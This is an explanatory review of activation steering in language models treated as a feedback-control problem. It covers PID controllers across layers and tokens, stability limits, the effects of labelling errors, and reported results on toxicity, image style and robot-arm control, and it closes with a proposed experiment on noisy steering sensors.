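A language model processes text in layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer receives a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes an updated list to the next layer. To build a steering vector, developers collect two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour they care about, such as civil and toxic text. They run both sets through the model, average the activations at a given layer, and subtract:

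r = average activation on wanted examples − average activation on unwanted examples

At run time they add this vector with a coefficient α:

new activation = old activation + α·r

Setting α = 1 moves the average activation for unwanted examples to the average for wanted ones, and a larger α moves it past that point. A variant called directional ablation removes the activation's component along r.

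Changing one layer's activations also changes those of every later layer, so some methods work through the layers in order. They compute the vector for the first layer and apply it before measuring the difference that remains at the second.

### Steering as proportional control

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat this procedure as a feedback loop in which the layers take the place of time steps. The error e(k) is the average gap between wanted and unwanted examples at layer k. For small gaps, it changes from layer to layer as

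e(k+1) = A·[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

Here u(k) is the vector added at layer k, and A describes how much the layer stretches or shrinks a small difference. The disturbance w(k) comes mainly from variation between examples, which the average leaves out.

Common steering methods set u(k) = Kp·e(k), which makes them proportional controllers. If e is a single number and A and w are constant, the gap settles at

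e = w / (1 − A·(1 − Kp))

This is zero only if w is zero. With A = 1, the equation is the one-setting control loop with gain Kp. That loop completely removes a one-time error, but here every layer adds another w. A controller that responds only to the current gap makes no correction when the gap is zero, so some gap must remain to offset each new w.

Nguyen and colleagues add two terms:

u(k) = Kp·e(k) + Ki·[e(0) + … + e(k−1)] + Kd·[e(k) − e(k−1)]

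The integral term, with gain Ki, adds up past errors, which removes the lasting error. But this sum only starts to fall once the error has changed sign, so the loop overshoots. The derivative term, with gain Kd, weakens the correction when the error is already shrinking quickly.

The table shows an illustrative case with A = 1, Kp = 0.5, a starting gap of 1 and a constant w of 0.1.

| Controller | Gap after 3 layers | Largest overshoot | Final gap |
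|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 0.30 | None | 0.20 |
| Ki = 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ki = 0.25, Kd = 0.2 | −0.11 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Ki = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ki = 0.1, Kd = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The derivative term reduces the overshoot when the integral gain is high and slightly increases it when the gain is low. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the term never makes the first overshoot larger. But their proof compares controllers with and without the term over a single step from the same state, and by the first overshoot the two will have reached different states.

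### The stable range of gain

Let M be the most that any layer can stretch a difference. Nguyen and colleagues show that proportional steering keeps the gap bounded if

1 − 1/M < Kp < 1 + 1/M

With an integral term, their condition is

q + M·Ki < 1

where q is the largest size of A·(1 − Kp). The proof of this second condition contains a sign error, so it does not cover the general case of layers that differ from each other. For a single number and a constant positive A, the condition does guarantee stability as long as Ki is positive.

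When Kp = 1, q is zero and Ki must stay below 1/M. The paper gives this limit as 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B, two open Google models. By the first formula, Kp must then be between 0.77 and 1.23 for the larger model and between 0.86 and 1.14 for the smaller one. The theory predicts that the gap closes fastest when Ki is about a quarter of its limit, but this also causes a large overshoot.

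The team checked these patterns in an untrained network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With proportional steering, the gap shrank and then levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought the gap close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

### Results on toxicity and image style

Nguyen and colleagues then steered two language models away from toxic text, using 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke it. For both steered versions in the table, they computed the vectors layer by layer. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the last column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

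| Model | Steering | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by AI judge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17% | 13.4% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Proportional | 0.68% | 3.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | PID | 0.51% | 2.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80% | 15.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Proportional | 1.21% | 5.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | PID | 0.72% | 4.4% | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement came from proportional steering. PID steering, which adds integral and derivative terms, did better than proportional steering alone in all four comparisons, but never by more than the reported spread between its own runs. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain Ki rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. A high Ki made results worse when the proportional gain Kp was low, but a small derivative term largely fixed this.

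The same method can steer an image generator. The team steered FLUX.1-schnell toward a "cyberpunk" or "steampunk" look on 512 prompts, at strengths from 0 to 1. The style became more pronounced as strength rose, and PID produced a stronger style than proportional steering at strengths between 0.4 and 0.8. With both methods, stronger steering also made the images match their prompts less well, and PID did slightly worse on this measure.

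### How labelling errors get in

In PID steering, the loop runs across layers. Its target, which developers choose in advance, is the average activation on the wanted examples. Developers do all the measuring while they build the vectors. When the model later answers a user, it adds the stored vectors regardless of what it is writing and without any check on the result.

Labelling mistakes therefore affect steering through the vector r. If the two sets of examples are the same size and labellers put a random share ε of the examples in the wrong set, each set's average moves toward the other's. With enough examples, the vector becomes (1 − 2ε)·r. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the vector is half as long but points the same way, so doubling α restores the original effect. With few examples, chance errors also change the vector's direction, and that change is the same for every prompt.

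Systematic errors are harder to repair. If labellers mistake confidence for honesty, r points partly toward confidence, and α multiplies that part along with the rest. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) studied both effects by corrupting the examples used to compute several vectors. Corruption that changed only a vector's length harmed steering, but retuning the length removed almost all of the harm. When the corrupting examples came from another behaviour, the vector turned toward that behaviour. A robust averaging method, designed to ignore outliers, helped in some cases, but in one it turned the vector further in the wrong direction.

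A controller that tracks its target more closely will also track a wrong target more closely. Suppose labelling errors put the target in the illustrative loop 0.2 too far along. The proportional controller stops 0.2 short of its target, which happens to be the right place. Adding the integral term removes that gap and leaves the model 0.2 past where it should be. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found that steering adjusted by feedback from a live reading moved a model further toward an unwanted target than constant steering of the same average strength, and produced fewer broken outputs (7.8% against 20.8%).

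### Feedback over time in robots

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) built a loop that runs over time and measures what the system actually does. They worked with OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. They picked ten of its neurons associated with motion and had a controller set their activation at every time step:

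α(t) = 4.0·e(t) + 0.5·(sum of errors so far) + 1.0·[e(t) − e(t−1)]

The error e(t) is the difference between a target and the arm's current height or speed. The target height was twice the starting height, and the target speed was 30 cm per second.

Babu and colleagues kept α between 0 and 20 because they had seen stronger steering make the robot worse at its tasks. In one example, strong upward steering made the arm lift a mug so high that the mug hit the top of the microwave it was meant to go into. They also kept the gains low because the derivative term can respond too strongly to noise in the measured error.

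The table averages their results over four groups of simulated tasks, with 20 attempts at each of 40 tasks.

| Steering | Success, height | Average height | Success, speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 79 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 79 cm | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 79 cm | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 76 cm | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
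| PID | 71.0% | 79 cm | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |

Strong fixed steering ruined the robot's performance without raising its average height or speed. With PID, the robot succeeded as often as it did without steering, but its movement barely changed. Weak fixed steering did about as well as PID. PID also raised a separate measure, of how long and how far the arm stayed above a threshold height, by less than 2%. This measure can catch brief changes that averages hide because the arm spends a lot of time low and still while it grips things.

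Results were more encouraging on a second set of tasks, where PID raised that height measure from 39 to 47, almost as high as with a fixed strength of 20. The robot succeeded 46% of the time with PID, 40% with no steering and 12.5% with the fixed strength. Babu and colleagues did not report results for weaker fixed strengths on these tasks, so feedback may not be the whole reason for the improvement. They also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, with task success as part of its reward, and it succeeded somewhat more often than PID.

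### Feedback from one token to the next

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, built a similar loop for language models. Their controller keeps the steering strength constant and decides at each token whether to steer at all. Its sensor is the position of the current activation along the steering direction. The error e is the shortfall from a target position, and ē is a running average of recent errors in which older ones gradually fade. The controller then steers with probability

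p = p₀ + κp·e + κi·ē

limited to between 0 and 1. A text that has drifted off target for some time therefore gets more steering than one with a single stray word.

To analyse stability, they assume that a share φ of the current reading carries over to the next token and that steering a token raises the next reading by g. The loop is then stable if φ − g·κp lies between 0 and 1 and g·κi stays below a limit, which is higher when the running average has a longer memory. The lasting error is proportional to

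1 / (1 − φ + g·(κp + κi))

With φ = 0.8, g = 0.5 and κp = 0.2, raising κi from 0 to 0.6 halves the lasting error. It cannot remove the error completely, because the running average gives less weight to older values over time.

Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions, and measured perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when they steered every token. Steering a random 80% of tokens only reduced it to 39.9, while the controller, limited to the same share of tokens, reduced it to 26.5. A simpler rule that steered the tokens furthest from the target, with no memory of earlier ones, reached 27.8, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right tokens. When the aim was to make the text sound fearful or sad, steering about half the tokens achieved around 90% of the effect of steering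 them all.

This controller measures the model's activations along the same direction in which it pushes them. If bad labels have skewed that direction, the measurement has the same error as the correction, so the reading can be on target while the model moves toward the labellers' mistake. Eshraghi and colleagues could tell that toxicity had fallen because a separate classifier scored the finished text.

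### What stronger steering costs

Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to its target. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models with features, which are directions in the activations that a second network has learned to identify. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.1% to 46.3% and 52.9% in two steered versions of the smaller model, and from 85.5% to 73.4% and 79.0% in two of the larger. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt caused no such drop, but it gave less control.

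Several studies have varied the coefficient. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven ways of asking questions. As the coefficient rose, the intended style became stronger, while fluency and formatting held up at first and then got worse. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model under uniform steering also wrote less coherent text at higher coefficients.

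When steering is meant to improve accuracy itself, the accuracy score reflects both the benefit and the damage. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tried steering coefficients from 0 to 0.5 on a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on two reasoning tests rose and then started to fall at 0.5, though a broad range of coefficients beat no steering. The curve resembles the one for best-of-n, but the cause is probably different. Strong steering can harm a model even if the vector is right, because it produces activations unlike those that occurred in training.

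### Whether one strength suits every prompt

The best coefficient can differ between prompts even when average accuracy has a broad peak. *Mind the Performance Gap* found that steering mostly either worked completely or had no effect, depending on the question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that success varies a lot between behaviours, and cites earlier work in which some vectors produced the opposite of the intended effect. For those vectors, a higher coefficient makes the error worse.

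A fixed coefficient can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, and methods that adapt it tend to do better. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) set the coefficient according to how typical an input's activations were, so that steering did not push them too far outside their typical range, and the text stayed coherent. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) kept the direction fixed and varied the coefficient with the context, which also worked better than a fixed coefficient.

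The best steering strength therefore seems to vary between prompts. Developers still choose it by ad hoc tuning, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). If they tune it on average results, they can miss prompts on which steering does nothing and others on which it does harm.

### A test with noisy or late readings

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how sensor noise or delay changes the best steering strength for a language model, or a steering loop that runs on live human ratings. Eshraghi and colleagues include random variation between tokens in their analysis, but they treat the sensor reading as exact and immediate. Babu and colleagues mention noise as a reason for low gains but don't vary it.

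An experiment could fill this gap with a controller that adjusts the steering coefficient at every token. Its sensor would be a classifier that scores the text so far, and the researchers would add errors of known size to the scores. Let G be the change in the next score per unit of measured error, φ the share of a score that carries over, and σw and σn the standard deviations of the random changes in the text and of the sensor noise. For a linear loop with no delay, the variance of the true error is

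V = (σw² + G²σn²) / (1 − (φ − G)²)

With φ = 0.9 and σw = 0.3, the best gain G is about 0.2 when σn = 1 and about 0.5 when σn = 0.3. A constant sensor error should shift the text by a fraction G/(1 − φ + G) of the error, which is 67% at G = 0.2 and 83% at G = 0.5. If the classifier needed five more tokens to produce a score, the largest stable gain would fall from 1.9 to about 0.34.

The researchers would run each combination of noise, offset and delay at several values of G. People who had not seen the classifier's scores would judge the finished texts, and a separate test would measure the model's accuracy on other tasks. Each run would also need a matching run with a constant coefficient of the same average strength, a comparison missing from the main robot results. In a second stage, human raters could replace the classifier. The model would pause for their verdicts in some runs and continue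 without them in others. If the best G did not fall as the noise increased, the linear formula would be a poor guide to steering.
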